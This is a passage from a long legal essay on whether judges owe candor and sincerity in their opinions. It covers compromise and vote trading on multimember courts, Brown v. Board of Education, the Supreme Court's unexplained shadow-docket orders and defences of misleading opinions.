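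Shapiro's models were Justices Robert Jackson and John Marshall Harlan and the appeals judge Henry Friendly. He quoted a tribute to Harlan, according to which students who regretted Harlan's position still turned to his opinion first for a full and candid account of the case. Fallon points out that no judge has time to write every opinion that way. Some judges may also decide well without being able to give a deep theory of why. Fallon would tolerate their thinner opinions but still count the lack of explanation as a loss.

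The two standards let critics call an opinion uninformative without calling its author dishonest, which is useful because the first charge is much easier to prove. The drawback is that a losing party may care most about the consideration that decided the case, and Fallon's theory often makes disclosing it admirable but optional.

### Judges who worry about the Court's standing

A consideration may influence a judge even if she thinks it has no place in legal reasoning. The usual example is concern for the Supreme Court's reputation. In *Casey*, Justices Sandra Day O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and David Souter kept what they called the essential holding of *Roe*. They argued that the Court needs a special reason to overrule a precedent, beyond thinking it wrong, and they were open about their concern for the Court's legitimacy.

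In his dissent, Scalia doubted that his colleagues believed what they wrote about precedent. The only principle he could see was that the Court "must be seen as standing by *Roe*", which he called "Realpolitik". He also found it "frightening" that the Court would decide a case differently to show that it could stand firm against public disapproval.

The first complaint is that the Justices were insincere, and the second is that they openly gave a bad reason. The two complaints are hard to press fully together. If concern for the Court's standing decided the case, the three Justices disclosed it at some length, and Hageman says they did so "clearly, candidly, and over strong objection". The charge of insincerity then applies only to the rest of the opinion, such as the passages arguing that *Roe* had not become unworkable. The Justices' apparent doubts about *Roe* do not prove the charge,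 because a judge who follows precedent will sometimes follow decisions she thinks wrong. Their treatment of other precedents would be better evidence. Scalia made that comparison in 2003, when the Court overruled its 1986 decision allowing states to criminalize gay sex, and he accused the majority of invoking precedent manipulatively. Fallon does not decide whether Scalia was right about *Casey*, but says that if he was, the Justices concerned "should be ashamed".

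In a *Notre Dame Law Review* note, Hageman illustrates the opposite approach with *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, the 2012 health insurance case. Chief Justice Roberts upheld the law's individual mandate under Congress's power to tax and wrote nothing about protecting the Court. Hageman assumes, for the sake of argument, that Roberts voted as he did to protect the Court. But Hageman concedes that Roberts may well have believed the tax argument, so the example illustrates a problem and is not evidence that Roberts concealed his reason.

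Hageman advises a judge moved by such a concern to give only a legal justification. He argues that disclosure would ask too much of her, show disrespect to the litigants and the public, and harm the courts' legitimacy. He adds that it would encourage other judges to think such reasoning normal and risk turning it into law. The last worry is the most persuasive, since lawyers cite what courts publish. If the Court announced that it had upheld a statute to protect its reputation, lawyers in the next case would argue about its reputation. The point about disrespect is weaker, because a Court that rules against a litigant to protect its image disrespects him whether or not it tells him.

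Whether a judge who follows Hageman's advice complies with PJS′ depends on what she thinks of the legal argument she publishes. Imagine three Justices, A, B and C, who all vote for the mandate because they fear for the Court. A also thinks the tax argument is sound and sufficient, so she can publish it and omit her fear without violating PJS′. B thinks the tax argument is wrong, so if she follows Hageman's advice and publishes it, she violates both PJS′ and Fallon's duty to believe. C thinks the legal arguments on each side are equally good and lets her fear break the tie. She complies with PJS′ if she still regards the tax argument as sufficient. If she thinks it was insufficient without her fear, she does not comply, and Fallon's rule would require her to disclose that fear.

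Hageman accepts a strong presumption against insincerity, but only where the judge's reasoning is legal. That restriction lets his advice cover B, and it is hard to defend. The public is owed a reason the judge believes even when her actual reason was improper. If anything, its claim is stronger then, since B has used the force of the state without a legal ground she accepts. Even if Hageman's arguments against disclosure show that B should not publish her fear, they do not show that she may publish something false instead. She could also have voted the other way.

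Fallon and Hageman agree that A does nothing seriously wrong by keeping quiet, but they disagree about whether she should. Ideally, Fallon would have judges disclose any moral or political consideration that influenced their decision, and he suggests that having to do so might discipline them. A Justice who would be embarrassed to write that she voted to protect the Court might reconsider her vote. Hageman thinks publishing the motive would make it respectable. Both effects are possible, and neither writer measures them.

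### Giving no reasons

A judge who cannot honestly defend a result might decline to defend it. She would not be insincere, because she would have asserted nothing, but she would still fail PJS′, which requires a published reason. Fallon's obligations generally would not apply to her unless the law required her to give reasons, and the Supreme Court held in 1972 that appeals courts have wide latitude over whether to write opinions. Individual Justices also sometimes concur in a result or dissent without explanation, and Fallon suggests that the duty to be intelligible may not apply to them. A duty that binds only judges who explain themselves gives judges some incentive to say nothing. White, for example, might have been safer in *Union Gas* if he had simply noted his vote.

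The harm done by a court's silence depends on what else the parties can read. The Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court decides roughly 50 to 80 cases a year with full briefing and argument and issues thousands of orders on other matters, including requests for review. When the Court refuses to hear a case, the lower court's decision stands, and the losing party can usually read that court's reasons.

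Sometimes the lower court has given no reasons either. In 2026, Texas sued the US Justice Department over a rule that let immigration judges shelve certain deportation cases. Within hours, the two sides jointly asked the judge to rule for Texas, and he did so the same day. Three cities and a legal services group tried to defend the rule, but he held that they lacked standing. Vladeck recounts in *Bonus 259* that the appeals court left these rulings in place without a written opinion, and that the Supreme Court then issued a one-sentence order refusing to step in, with no reasons and no noted dissents.

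Emergency orders can do more damage. If the Supreme Court grants a party's request to suspend a lower court's ruling during an appeal and doesn't explain why, it replaces a reasoned ruling with an unreasoned one. Critics call this part of the Court's work the "shadow docket". Stanford Law School's *The Supreme Court's Shadow Docket Signaling and the Racial Politics of Immigration* (2026) counts 34 emergency applications from the second Trump administration by the end of 2025, compared with 19 under President Biden. *A Troubling Milestone* (Morales, 2026), an analysis for the news organization ProPublica, found that the term ending in October 2025 was the first in which the Court decided more cases on this docket than after oral argument.

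The Trump administration has usually won on the Supreme Court's shadow docket. The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026), from an advocacy institute, puts its success rate at 80 percent. That figure needs some care because the administration chooses which losses to bring to the Court. Stephen Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor and a leading critic of the shadow docket, told NPR in an interview carried by Connecticut Public (2025) that by mid-July 2025 the Court had suspended 15 of more than a hundred rulings against Trump initiatives. The Court did explain some of its orders. A press report republished as Reader Supported News' *Supreme Court Keeps Ruling in Trump's Favor, but Doesn't Say Why* gives Vladeck's tally for ten weeks of that year, in which the administration won seven times without explanation and the Court issued about as many emergency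 orders with at least a little explanation.

Much of the burden of the Supreme Court's brief emergency orders falls on lower courts. More than three dozen federal judges told the *New York Times* that the orders had left them confused about how to proceed, Reason (2025) reported. Their position is harder because the Justices treat these orders as binding in similar cases, which surprised some judges, according to The Daily Record's *Supreme Court expands 'emergency' docket — and Trump's power* (2025). When an order gives no reasons, judges cannot tell from it which features of the earlier case mattered.

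Litigation over deportations to "third countries", where the deportees may have no ties, shows the difficulty. In June 2025 the Court lifted, without explanation, an order requiring certain procedures before such removals. It did much the same in 2026, although two lower courts had concluded that the deportees had a right to a chance to show that they might face torture. Vladeck objects in *254. Four Things That (Really) Bother Me About "D.V.D. III"* that the Justices owed an explanation before exposing people to that risk. The Court may have doubted that the right exists, or thought that delaying removals during the litigation would harm the government too much. A lower court would need to know which before ruling on the next deportee's case.

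Silence also makes it harder to check whether judges are sincere. On September 10, 2026, the Court blocked Missouri from using a redrawn congressional map. ProPublica's *The New Supreme Court* notes that the Court published neither an opinion nor the votes. Scalia and Krotoszynski looked for insincerity by comparing the reasons judges gave in different cases. Readers can't make that comparison when judges give no reasons, and they can't hold a Justice to a vote she never acknowledged.

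The practical defence of unexplained orders is that they are faster to issue. Kannon Shanmugam, a Supreme Court lawyer quoted in NewsNation's *Trump notches winning streak in Supreme Court emergency docket deluge*, said that getting the Justices to agree on reasoning takes time, though he would prefer more reasoning, all else being equal. Another defence is that a hurried explanation may commit the Court too early. Executive Functions' *The Supreme Court Is Not Cowering Before Trump on the Shadow Docket* grants that whether the Court has given enough reasons is a real question, but argues that it should not go "bigger and bolder" in interim rulings.

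A short, tentative explanation can leave a good deal unclear, even if it seems to meet both concerns. In May 2025 the Court took two pages to explain why Trump could dismiss two leaders of independent agencies. Lawyers soon disagreed about what the pages meant, and the dispute came back to the Court in another application. On September 14, 2026, the Court refused to let the Postal Service enforce new rules on mail-in ballots. It wrote that the government was "unlikely to succeed on the merits" and that the equitable factors did not favour it. Those are the tests for emergency relief, and the Court did not explain why the government had failed them. This is not much more informative than the one-line opinion about *Marbury*. The New Republic's *One of the Best Supreme Court Decisions in Years Is Still Alarming* points out that the Court had issued a ten-page opinion a month before, in an earlier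 round of the dispute.

Readers tend to fill such gaps with whatever individual Justices write. The Washington Times (2025) described Justice Brett Kavanaugh as "a kind of court interpreter" because he often explained his votes when the majority did not. In the Postal Service case, he wrote a paragraph expressing some support for the agency's legal authority. Vladeck, in *250. What We Learned from USPS v. California*, infers from the order that at least five other Justices thought the agency would lose on that question. If Vladeck is right, a lower court that took Kavanaugh's paragraph as the majority's explanation would have misread the majority.

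Shanmugam's point about agreement does give silence one advantage over a forced opinion. If five Justices would suspend a ruling for three different reasons, an opinion giving one reason for all of them would misstate some of their views. But the Justices could say in one sentence that they agree on the result and not on the reasons. Lower courts would then know not to look for a shared rule behind the order.

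## Unanimity, compromise and diplomatic wording

Judges who agree on a result often disagree about the reasons, and they can publish a single majority opinion only if some of them compromise. Moskovitz (2022), in *On Unanimous Opinions*, imagines a justice who has qualms about a draft but signs it anyway because the chief justice wants the greater force of a unanimous court. He asks whether the public has a right to know about her qualms. It probably doesn't if she would only have worded the opinion differently. The question is harder if she thinks part of what she signed is wrong.

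### Why judges sign

On the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., two of the three judges on a panel must agree on reasons before their opinion can serve as precedent. Wald, who had been a judge there for some sixteen years, described the effects in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995). If two judges agree only on who wins, each gives her own reasons, and lawyers cannot tell how the court will decide the next case. Most judges will therefore give up the reasons they prefer in order to win a colleague's agreement.

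According to Caminker (2000), in *Strategic Voting on Multimember Courts*, a majority that splits over its reasons leaves the law less clear, sets a weaker precedent, and gives the public no single coherent justification. The split in *Union Gas*, where five Justices agreed that Congress had a power but not on why, had at least the first two effects. Justice Powell wanted to avoid such a split in *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), a case about whether people could sue a former president for damages over his official acts. He told Chief Justice Warren Burger that the Court might have no majority opinion if everyone kept to their first preferences. He thought this case especially needed one, so he offered to defer to the wishes of Burger and two others.

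Caminker suggests that officials are more likely to obey a unanimous opinion and later judges less likely to abandon it, and that Justices seem to seek unanimity when they expect a challenge to the Court's authority. Judges also have to work together for years, and one who insists on her own wording in every case may find her colleagues less accommodating when she needs their votes.

*The Inevitability of Strategic Voting at the Supreme Court* (2012), a post on the politics and law blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, finds nothing unethical in this. It argues that judges will make concessions if a precedent needs a majority. The post cites the political scientists Lee Epstein and Jack Knight, who found that in more than half of cases a Justice changed a vote or the author changed the opinion to reflect colleagues' comments. That figure shows how much judges influence one another, but some of those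 changes must have come from persuasion rather than compromise, and a judge who has changed her mind can sign the result with complete sincerity.

### Brown v. Board of Education

Defenders of compromise most often cite *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). Black families in four states had challenged laws that sent their children to separate schools. Under *Plessy*, states could separate people by race if they provided equal facilities. The Supreme Court first heard the cases in December 1952, could not settle on a decision and ordered a second argument. Chief Justice Fred Vinson died before it took place, and President Eisenhower replaced him with Earl Warren, the governor of California. Justice Felix Frankfurter later wrote that a decision under Vinson would have produced four dissents and several opinions from the majority.

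At the Justices' private conference in December 1953, Warren said he thought segregation rested on a belief that Black people were inferior. He then proposed that they discuss the cases without voting, so that nobody would have to defend a position he had already taken. Most Justices were ready to end school segregation, but two were likely to write separately.

Justice Jackson wanted segregation to end but could not find a basis for ending it in the usual legal sources. He told his colleagues that he could go along with the decision as a political one, and he drafted an opinion of his own. Justice Stanley Reed thought segregation was constitutional and was prepared to dissent. According to Reed's law clerk, Warren told Reed that he was now alone and had to decide whether a dissent was really best for the country. Reed decided not to dissent. Jackson had a heart attack that spring, and Warren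 took his draft of the Court's opinion to him in hospital. Jackson agreed to join it and left the hospital to be on the bench when Warren read out the unanimous opinion on May 17, 1954.

Warren had told his colleagues that the opinion should be short, readable by the public and "non-rhetorical, unemotional and, above all, non-accusatory". White officials in the South would have to carry out the ruling, and he did not want to give them an insult to rally against. In the opinion, he called the history of the Fourteenth Amendment inconclusive, stressed the importance of education and held that separation harms Black children by giving them a feeling of inferiority. He did not accuse anyone of intending that harm, although he had told the justices in conference that segregation rested on a belief in Black inferiority.

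Warren's restraint seems compatible with PJS′, the rule that a judge must publish a reason she believes sufficient and offer no others as her own. Nothing suggests that he doubted the harm to children or thought it an insufficient reason for the decision. He left out another reason that many readers would have wanted to hear, but that was a lapse in candor only if candor requires full disclosure.

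Jackson and Reed are harder to assess. If Warren's draft persuaded them, they signed sincerely. If Reed still thought that the Constitution allowed segregation, and signed because a dissent would have helped those who meant to defy the ruling, he endorsed reasons he rejected. Jackson's sincerity depends on whether he came to accept the harm to children as a sufficient ground or still saw the ruling as a political choice that the opinion presented as law. Neither man published an explanation. If either did sign insincerely in *Brown*, he had about as good a reason as a judge could have, since a dissent would have given segregationists a respectable legal text to quote for years.

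### "All deliberate speed"

The 1954 opinion did not address when the schools had to change. The Court heard argument on that question in April 1955. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for a deadline no later than September 1956, while a lawyer for a South Carolina school district declined to promise Warren that the district would obey at all. On May 31 the Court, again unanimously, sent the cases back to the lower courts without setting a deadline and told them to see that the children were admitted to non-segregated schools "with all deliberate speed".

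This was a large concession. People who prove that a state is violating their constitutional rights can normally expect a court to stop the violation promptly, and these plaintiffs were children who might finish school before the remedy arrived, as many did. In the 1963–64 school year, only about 1% of Black children in the eleven states of the old Confederacy attended school with white children. The Court announced in 1964 that the time for mere deliberate speed had run out, and in 1969 it ordered districts to end their dual systems at once.

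The Court justified the delay by citing school buildings, transport, staff and the redrawing of district boundaries. It added that constitutional principles could not "yield simply because of disagreement with them". Yet the Justices had good reason to fear resistance from white officials and parents, and historians generally regard that fear as a major reason for the delay. The law professor Paul Gewirtz, whom Schwartzman quotes, wrote that the Court had failed to acknowledge its true reasons.

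Whether the Justices were insincere depends on whether they thought practical problems such as buses and boundaries were enough to justify an order with no deadline. If they did, they were only keeping quiet about an additional reason. If they thought only the expected resistance could justify it, they gave the plaintiffs a justification they themselves considered insufficient. In either case, the sentence about disagreement could mislead readers. The Justices may have meant only that resistance could not stop desegregation, but many people would think they meant that it had no influence on the timing.

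The Court's silence can fairly be defended, because announcing that it was delaying in expectation of disobedience would have taught segregationists that threats worked. But the silence also made it hard for the plaintiffs to challenge the reason, and lower court judges had to guess whether local hostility was a legitimate ground for waiting. Gewirtz also doubted that a careful and candid explanation would have provoked more resistance than the Court met.

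### Powell and the tax case

Powell had a less public-spirited motive for joining Blackmun's opinion in *Frank Lyon* in 1978. He did not want to upset Blackmun, who was spending months deciding what to do in *Bakke*. *Frank Lyon* was about whether a company that had bought a bank's new headquarters and leased it straight back could take an owner's tax deductions.

Powell violated the principle of sincerity if he rejected Blackmun's reasoning, but not if he thought it good enough and would merely have relied on other reasons himself. Schwartzman adds in his talk that in the second case Powell was not fully candid, but no litigant would have had grounds to complain. Schwartzman also allows that Powell may have disliked only the writing or construction of the opinion, which would raise no issue of sincerity because nobody assumes that a judge who signs an opinion endorses its prose.

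If Powell did reject the reasoning, the usual defence of compromise does little to justify his joining the opinion. Seven Justices joined the majority, so Blackmun would have had a binding precedent without him, and no public crisis called for a united Court. Powell agreed with the outcome, so his silence did not change who won, but tax lawyers would have benefited from knowing that one of the seven thought the reasoning was wrong. Blackmun later provided the fifth vote in *Bakke* for letting universities consider race, though that does not show that Powell's courtesy secured it.

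### Trading votes

Powell may have made what Caminker would call a tacit trade. In such a trade, a Justice quickly joins a colleague's opinion despite what he regards as a minor error, partly to encourage her to join an opinion of his that matters more to him. Caminker thinks tacit trades are common, while explicit bargains are rare or perhaps nonexistent.

Caminker defines a judge's vote as sincere if she supports the position she would adopt if she were alone on the court. Her vote is strategic if she supports another position because, given her colleagues' views, it will produce a better collective result. He assumes that she is trying to get the law right and has no interest in her own career or politics. To decide whether a compromise is worthwhile, she estimates how bad each possible error would be, considering what is at stake, how far the rule departs from the right one, whether people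 can contract around it, how long it is likely to last and how sure she is that it is wrong.

He illustrates an explicit trade with two imaginary Justices, Wapner and Judy. One case is about whether a police search was legal, and the other is about whether a method of execution is cruel. Wapner favours the defendant in both cases, and Judy favours the state. Each is in the majority in one case and the minority in the other, and cares more about the case he or she is losing. They agree to switch votes, Wapner in the search case and Judy in the execution case.

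| | Search case | Execution case |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere votes | 5–4 for the defendant | 5–4 for the state |
| Traded votes | 5–4 for the state | 5–4 for the defendant |

Suppose Wapner scores a wrong ruling on the search as an error of 2 and a wrong ruling on the execution as an error of 10, while Judy scores them 9 and 3. If they vote sincerely, Wapner is left with an error of 10 and Judy with one of 9. If they trade votes, their errors fall to 2 and 3. Both Justices think the trade improves the law, and both rulings are the reverse of what the Court would otherwise have decided, even though no Justice has changed her mind about either case.

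The defendant in the search case can object that he would have won if every judge had voted on their view of his case, and that his lawyer could not have argued against a trade he had no way of knowing about. Caminker replies that judges already let outside considerations affect a case's result, for example when they follow a precedent they think wrong. He adds that Wapner can give a reasoned legal defence of his choice by treating it as a choice between two pairs of rulings.

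The comparison between vote trading and following precedent is weak on candor. A judge who follows a precedent she dislikes can say so in her opinion, and the losing side can argue that the precedent does not apply. Wapner would have to sign an opinion upholding a search he thinks was illegal, and the opinion would not mention the execution case, which is the reason for his vote. Caminker grants that vote trading conflicts with candor, but points out that a strict duty of candor would also condemn many accepted compromises, such as those that produce unanimous opinions. A defender of PJS′ can agree and reply that some of those compromises are wrong.

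Caminker also discusses a Justice who acts alone. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Justice Brennan had earlier argued that laws treating the sexes differently must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, but in *Craig* he wrote an opinion using an intermediate test. Caminker suggests Brennan may have wanted a firm precedent for the intermediate test before more conservative Justices could adopt a weaker one.

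PJS′ does not clearly condemn this. A law that fails the intermediate test would certainly fail strict scrutiny, so Brennan could sincerely regard that failure as a sufficient reason to strike it down. He could even have written that the law failed the intermediate test and that the Court need not decide whether to apply a stricter one, but that would not have established the precedent he wanted. If he presented the intermediate test as the right one while still believing in strict scrutiny, he was sincere about why the law fell but not about what the Constitution requires, which is what later litigants care about more.

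Outsiders can rarely tell when a particular Justice is voting strategically, so researchers look for patterns. Clark, Montagnes and Spenkuch (2022), in *Politics from the Bench*, found that a Justice's ideology predicts her vote better when that vote is pivotal, especially where it matters for setting a clear precedent. This may be because Justices go along with colleagues more readily when their own vote will not change anything. Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser, in *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts*, present a mathematical model in which strategic votes produce majorities that make a court look less polarized than it is. Both works are reasons not to take a lopsided vote as proof of agreement, though neither shows that a particular Justice signed something she disbelieved.

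### When honest votes do not add up

Judges can also run into trouble when nobody trades anything. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) describes three judges in a contract dispute. The plaintiff wins only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
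| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on the case as a whole, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on each issue and combine the answers, the plaintiff wins, because two judges find a contract and two find a breach. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox. In *The One and the Many* (1993), they propose that judges who face it should discuss which method suits the case and then choose one by "metavote".

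The paradox matters for sincerity because Y and Z cannot honestly share an opinion. Y thinks the defendant should win because there was no contract, Z thinks he should win because there was no breach, and each rejects the other's reason. If they insist on a single set of reasons, one of them has to sign something she thinks is false. If the judges vote on each issue instead, Y may be tempted to vote insincerely. She knows that an honest vote on breach will make the defendant liable, which she thinks is wrong, so she may vote that there was no breach. That would produce the result that two of the three judges favour.

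Y and Z can avoid this by publishing two short opinions. Judges can be equally open when they disagree about what should happen to the case. According to *The Mechanics of Judicial Vote Switching*, the Supreme Court has occasionally split three ways between upholding a decision, overturning it and sending it back, until a Justice switched votes to create a majority. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), which concerned an American citizen held as an enemy combatant, Justice Souter wrote that the government had no authority to hold the citizen, but that he was voting to send the case back for a hearing because the Court would otherwise have had no majority for any order.

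### Courts that never publish a dissent

The judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union, one from each member state, deliberate in secret and decide by majority. The court then issues one judgment, with no dissents or concurrences, which lists the judges who took part but not how they voted. Governments appoint the judges for six-year terms and can reappoint them, so secrecy protects a judge who rules against her own country. The European Court of Human Rights publishes separate opinions, but its judges serve a single nine-year term, so they have less to fear from the government that nominated them.

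An outvoted judge in Luxembourg is not insincere when her name appears on a judgment she opposed, because readers know the rules and do not take her name as a sign that she agrees. An American judge who signs an opinion without writing separately does not have this defense, because her readers assume that she accepts at least its central reasoning. The European practice therefore does not excuse Reed or Powell, but it does show that a respected court can work without reporting each judge's view.

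The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment without separate opinions, so readers cannot tell whether the vote was close or whether the majority agreed on its reasons. Critics have long complained that the judgments are terse. A judge called the rapporteur drafts each one, and colleagues who disagree with a passage may find it easiest to cut it. In many cases an advocate general, who does not vote, gives a reasoned opinion before the judges decide. The court publishes that opinion under the advocate general's name, so litigants can at least compare the judgment with a fuller argument.

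### Signing part of an opinion

In reply to the case for compromise, Schwartzman argues that a duty of sincerity leaves judges plenty of room for it. A judge may endorse any ground she thinks sufficient, even if she would have preferred another, as Judge J did when he relied on the tenant's lease. Schwartzman has some sympathy with the objection that judges should always give the best reason they have, but he rejects it because such a rule would prevent this kind of agreement for little gain.

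Suppose a different panel agrees that the tenant should win, and the draft opinion relies both on the lease and on a general duty of landlords to keep stairs safe. One judge accepts the first ground but thinks the second is wrong. Fallon would let her sign the whole opinion because she accepts enough of it. Under PJS′ she could not, but she could ask her colleagues to remove the second ground, or join only the part about the lease and say why. If she joins only that part, the lease ground has three votes and the general duty has two, which is still a majority. The next tenant can rely on either ground, and his lawyer will know that the general duty has less support.

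Schwartzman also doubts that separate opinions do the harm that critics predict. Judges expect colleagues to disagree with them, and he finds little evidence that sincere disagreement spoils their working relations. Courts in some stable legal systems still let each judge give her own opinion. Unanimity did not secure public acceptance of *Brown*, which met massive resistance, and the Court suffered no lasting crisis after dividing bitterly in *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election. These examples weaken the claim that a court needs unanimity to keep its authority, but they cannot show what would have happened if Reed had dissented in *Brown*. Stephen Ellmann, who defends the compromise in *Brown*, concedes that it is hard to know whether unanimity made a great difference.

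Some separate opinions probably cause friction. Larsen and Devins (2026) discuss stalling tactics and judges' need to have the last word, and suggest abandoning dissents from decisions not to rehear a case. Judges could give those up without being less sincere, because a judge who disagrees with a refusal to rehear a case can stay silent without putting her name to reasons she rejects.

Tactful wording is a problem only when it leaves a judge asserting something she does not believe. A judge may cut an insult, or a ground that a colleague dislikes, if she thinks what remains justifies the result. Schwartzman points out that she may not always think so. Two judges might believe that a decision needs two reasons, but drop one to win a third vote. They may believe every sentence left in the opinion, but they are now presenting the remaining reason as sufficient when they think it is not.

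Wald gives a more ordinary example. When a panel agrees on most of an appeal but not on one issue, the author may omit that issue, or write that the appellant's other arguments "do not merit further discussion". The omission may do the appellant no harm if she has already won on another ground, but if she has lost, the judges owe her an answer. If they argued about the issue at length before agreeing on that phrase, they have told her something they know to be false.

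## Defences of misleading opinions

Some writers defend judges who mislead people on purpose. They argue that a court may do so to keep people's support, to make them comply with the law, or to save someone from a law too unjust to enforce. By contrast, judges who sign a compromise opinion usually want agreement, and any false impression they leave is a side effect.

Some false statements in judicial opinions mislead no one. Goldsworthy (2011), in *The Limits of Judicial Fidelity to Law*, distinguishes lies and deliberate half-truths from "fig leaves", which cover something embarrassing but fool nobody. His example is the medieval English Court of Exchequer, which could enforce only debts to the Crown. A merchant collecting an ordinary debt therefore pleaded that he owed the Crown money and could not pay it because the defendant had not paid him. In time everyone knew that this was a formula.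 But a statement that lawyers recognize as a fig leaf may still deceive the general public, whose support courts are anxious to keep.

### Keeping the public's support

Scott Idleman set out the prudential view at length in 1995. According to Schwartzman, Idleman thought judges must often give up some candor to protect the perceived legitimacy of the courts, to keep legal doctrine clear and continuous, and to stay on good terms with one another. Michael Wells, whom Fallon cites, argued in 2007 that candor should sometimes yield to "sociological legitimacy", which a court has if people accept its authority, whether or not they should.

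Most people cannot work out whether a ruling follows from the law. They may accept a ruling they dislike because they believe the law required it, and reject it if the judges admit that the law was unclear and that they decided the case on their political views. Prudential writers conclude that judges must give reasons people will accept. Krotoszynski also thought that courts depend on persuasion, but he concluded that judges must give their real reasons.

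The political scientist Martin Shapiro (not the David Shapiro who defended judicial candor) went further in a 1994 article, "Judges as Liars". In Goldsworthy's summary, judges everywhere attribute their decisions to existing law, even when it gives no answer and they have to make new law. They do so because a losing party will accept defeat more readily if the law seems to have required it. Shapiro concluded that judges "necessarily lie because that is the nature of the activity they engage in."

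Judges who make new law are not necessarily insincere. A judge who thinks the law leaves a question open can say so and explain her choice. Others who claim only to follow the law may believe it. Justice Benjamin Cardozo said that judges who innovate tend to disguise the innovation even from themselves, and a judge who has done that is mistaken rather than insincere.

The best evidence against Martin Shapiro comes from judges' complaints about one another. In the 1990s the political scientist David Robertson interviewed all the Law Lords, who then formed Britain's highest court. Goldsworthy reports that in most of the interviews they talked about "cheating", by which they meant reaching a result that accepted legal reasoning did not allow. One said he had dissented because the majority were cheating. Judges who thought lying was simply their job would have had no reason to make this accusation.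 A few Law Lords did admit small lapses of their own, which confirms that some cheating happens. Robertson concluded that they seldom needed to cheat because the law gave them so much discretion.

Schwartzman cites Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt's *Tragic Choices* (1978) for the argument that openly recognizing a choice between conflicting moral values can be destructive to a society's values. A court might, for example, have to decide which of two patients gets a hospital's only dialysis machine. If the judges write that one patient's life is better worth saving, they damage the belief that all lives have equal value. If they write that the hospital's waiting list settled the matter, the belief survives, partly because people don't notice the court acting against it. But the losing patient's family will then argue about the waiting list, and nobody will examine the real reason, which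 may have been the patient's age.

In a 2003 book that Goldsworthy quotes, Posner wrote that many of the most admired judicial opinions, including *Brown*, are considerably disingenuous. He argued that if this made them illegitimate, the courts would have been in a crisis of legitimacy since *Marbury*. Many people believe that Chief Justice John Marshall lied in *Marbury* about the meaning of a statute so that he could reach the question of whether courts may strike statutes down. Most commentators nevertheless praise the opinion as shrewd statesmanship.

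The courts' survival shows that they can withstand some insincerity, but not that they needed it. It also doesn't answer Schwartzman, whose principle concerns whether a judge has justified a particular decision to the people it binds. A judge can fail to do that without causing a crisis. Posner himself wrote in a 2016 book, which Fallon quotes, that judges shouldn't lie but have "no general duty of candor", and must balance candor against other interests. This is hard to reconcile with his praise for disingenuous opinions, because a judge can mislead readers as badly by choosing what to leave out as by lying.

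### Bush v. Gore

In December 2000 the Supreme Court stopped the recount of presidential votes in Florida, which made George W. Bush president. The majority held that the recount denied voters equal protection because counties judged ballots by different standards, and it limited that reasoning to the case before it. According to Goldsworthy, leading scholars accused the majority, all Republican appointees, of intellectual dishonesty, and some thought the motive was plainly partisan.

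The law professor David Strauss offered a more generous reading: the Court may have knowingly acted without legal justification to prevent some greater harm. Goldsworthy suggests that the Justices might have had in mind an escalating constitutional crisis and a Florida Supreme Court that was bending the law to help Al Gore. Posner defended the outcome on pragmatic grounds. If the Justices did act for such reasons, the prudential case for concealing them is fairly strong, because admitting that they had no legal ground for stopping the count would have done little to calm the country.

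But a majority that simply wanted Bush to win could have published the same opinion. Voters who have only the published reason cannot tell whether a deception was public-spirited or partisan. The Justices may have had trouble telling too, since people easily believe that the country needs the result they prefer.

Schwartzman cites the political scientist James Gibson, who concluded in 2007 that *Bush v. Gore* had not undermined public confidence in the Court. Jeffrey Yates and Andrew Whitford had argued in 2002 that the decision would do no lasting damage.

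Gibson's finding poses a problem for both sides. David Shapiro expected people to grow cynical about judges once they discovered a lack of candor, but confidence in the Court held up after prominent scholars accused it of dishonesty in the most closely watched case in decades. The prudential argument assumes that courts are too fragile to admit that the law is unclear, but if the Court could survive that accusation, it could probably survive such an admission in an ordinary case.

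The finding also doesn't separate the effect of the Court's reasons from the effect of the result. Bush's supporters had little cause to lose confidence whatever the opinion said, and most of Gore's probably never read it. To isolate the effect of candor, researchers would have to show everyone the same ruling, give some people a candid explanation and others a misleading one, and then tell part of the second group what the judges had really thought. Asking whether people prefer reasons that sound legal would not be enough, because a judge may sincerely believe such reasons.

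MacDonnell (2020), in *Practical Truth*, answers the prudential writers with an argument about persuasion, which is also their concern. He follows Aristotle, who thought a speaker's character was almost the most authoritative means of persuasion, especially where there is room for doubt. Most cases that reach the Supreme Court leave room for doubt, so the Justices need readers to trust them, and MacDonnell argues that this trust depends above all on whether they appear honest.

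Judges who are honest may still not be believed. In a 1988 presidential debate, a questioner asked Michael Dukakis whether he would want the death penalty for the killer if his wife were raped and murdered. Dukakis, who had always opposed the death penalty, said no. MacDonnell thinks the answer was probably honest but did not seem credible. He warns that Justices are most likely to look dishonest when they deal with awkward precedents, decide politically charged cases or change their own positions.

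MacDonnell also says that a judge must be candid to appear honest, which is doubtful. A skilful writer can seem honest while misleading people, and an argument about persuasion gives her no reason to avoid a deception nobody will discover. The argument does give the Supreme Court a practical reason for caution, since lawyers, scholars and other officials read its opinions closely and are likely to notice a deception.

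### Announcing a stricter rule than the court wants

A court may also mislead people about what the law requires. Gilbert (2015), in *Insincere Rules*, explains how this might improve their behaviour. He calls a rule insincere if its maker wants people to do something other than what the rule demands. For example, a legislature that thinks 55 miles per hour is the best speed might set the limit at 45 and expect many drivers to go 55.

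Part of the effect comes from punishment. In Missouri, when Gilbert wrote, a driver paid $20 for driving 5 miles per hour over the limit and $30 for driving 10 over. If the state lowered a limit from 55 to 50, the fine for driving at 60 would rise from $20 to $30, although the schedule of fines would not change.

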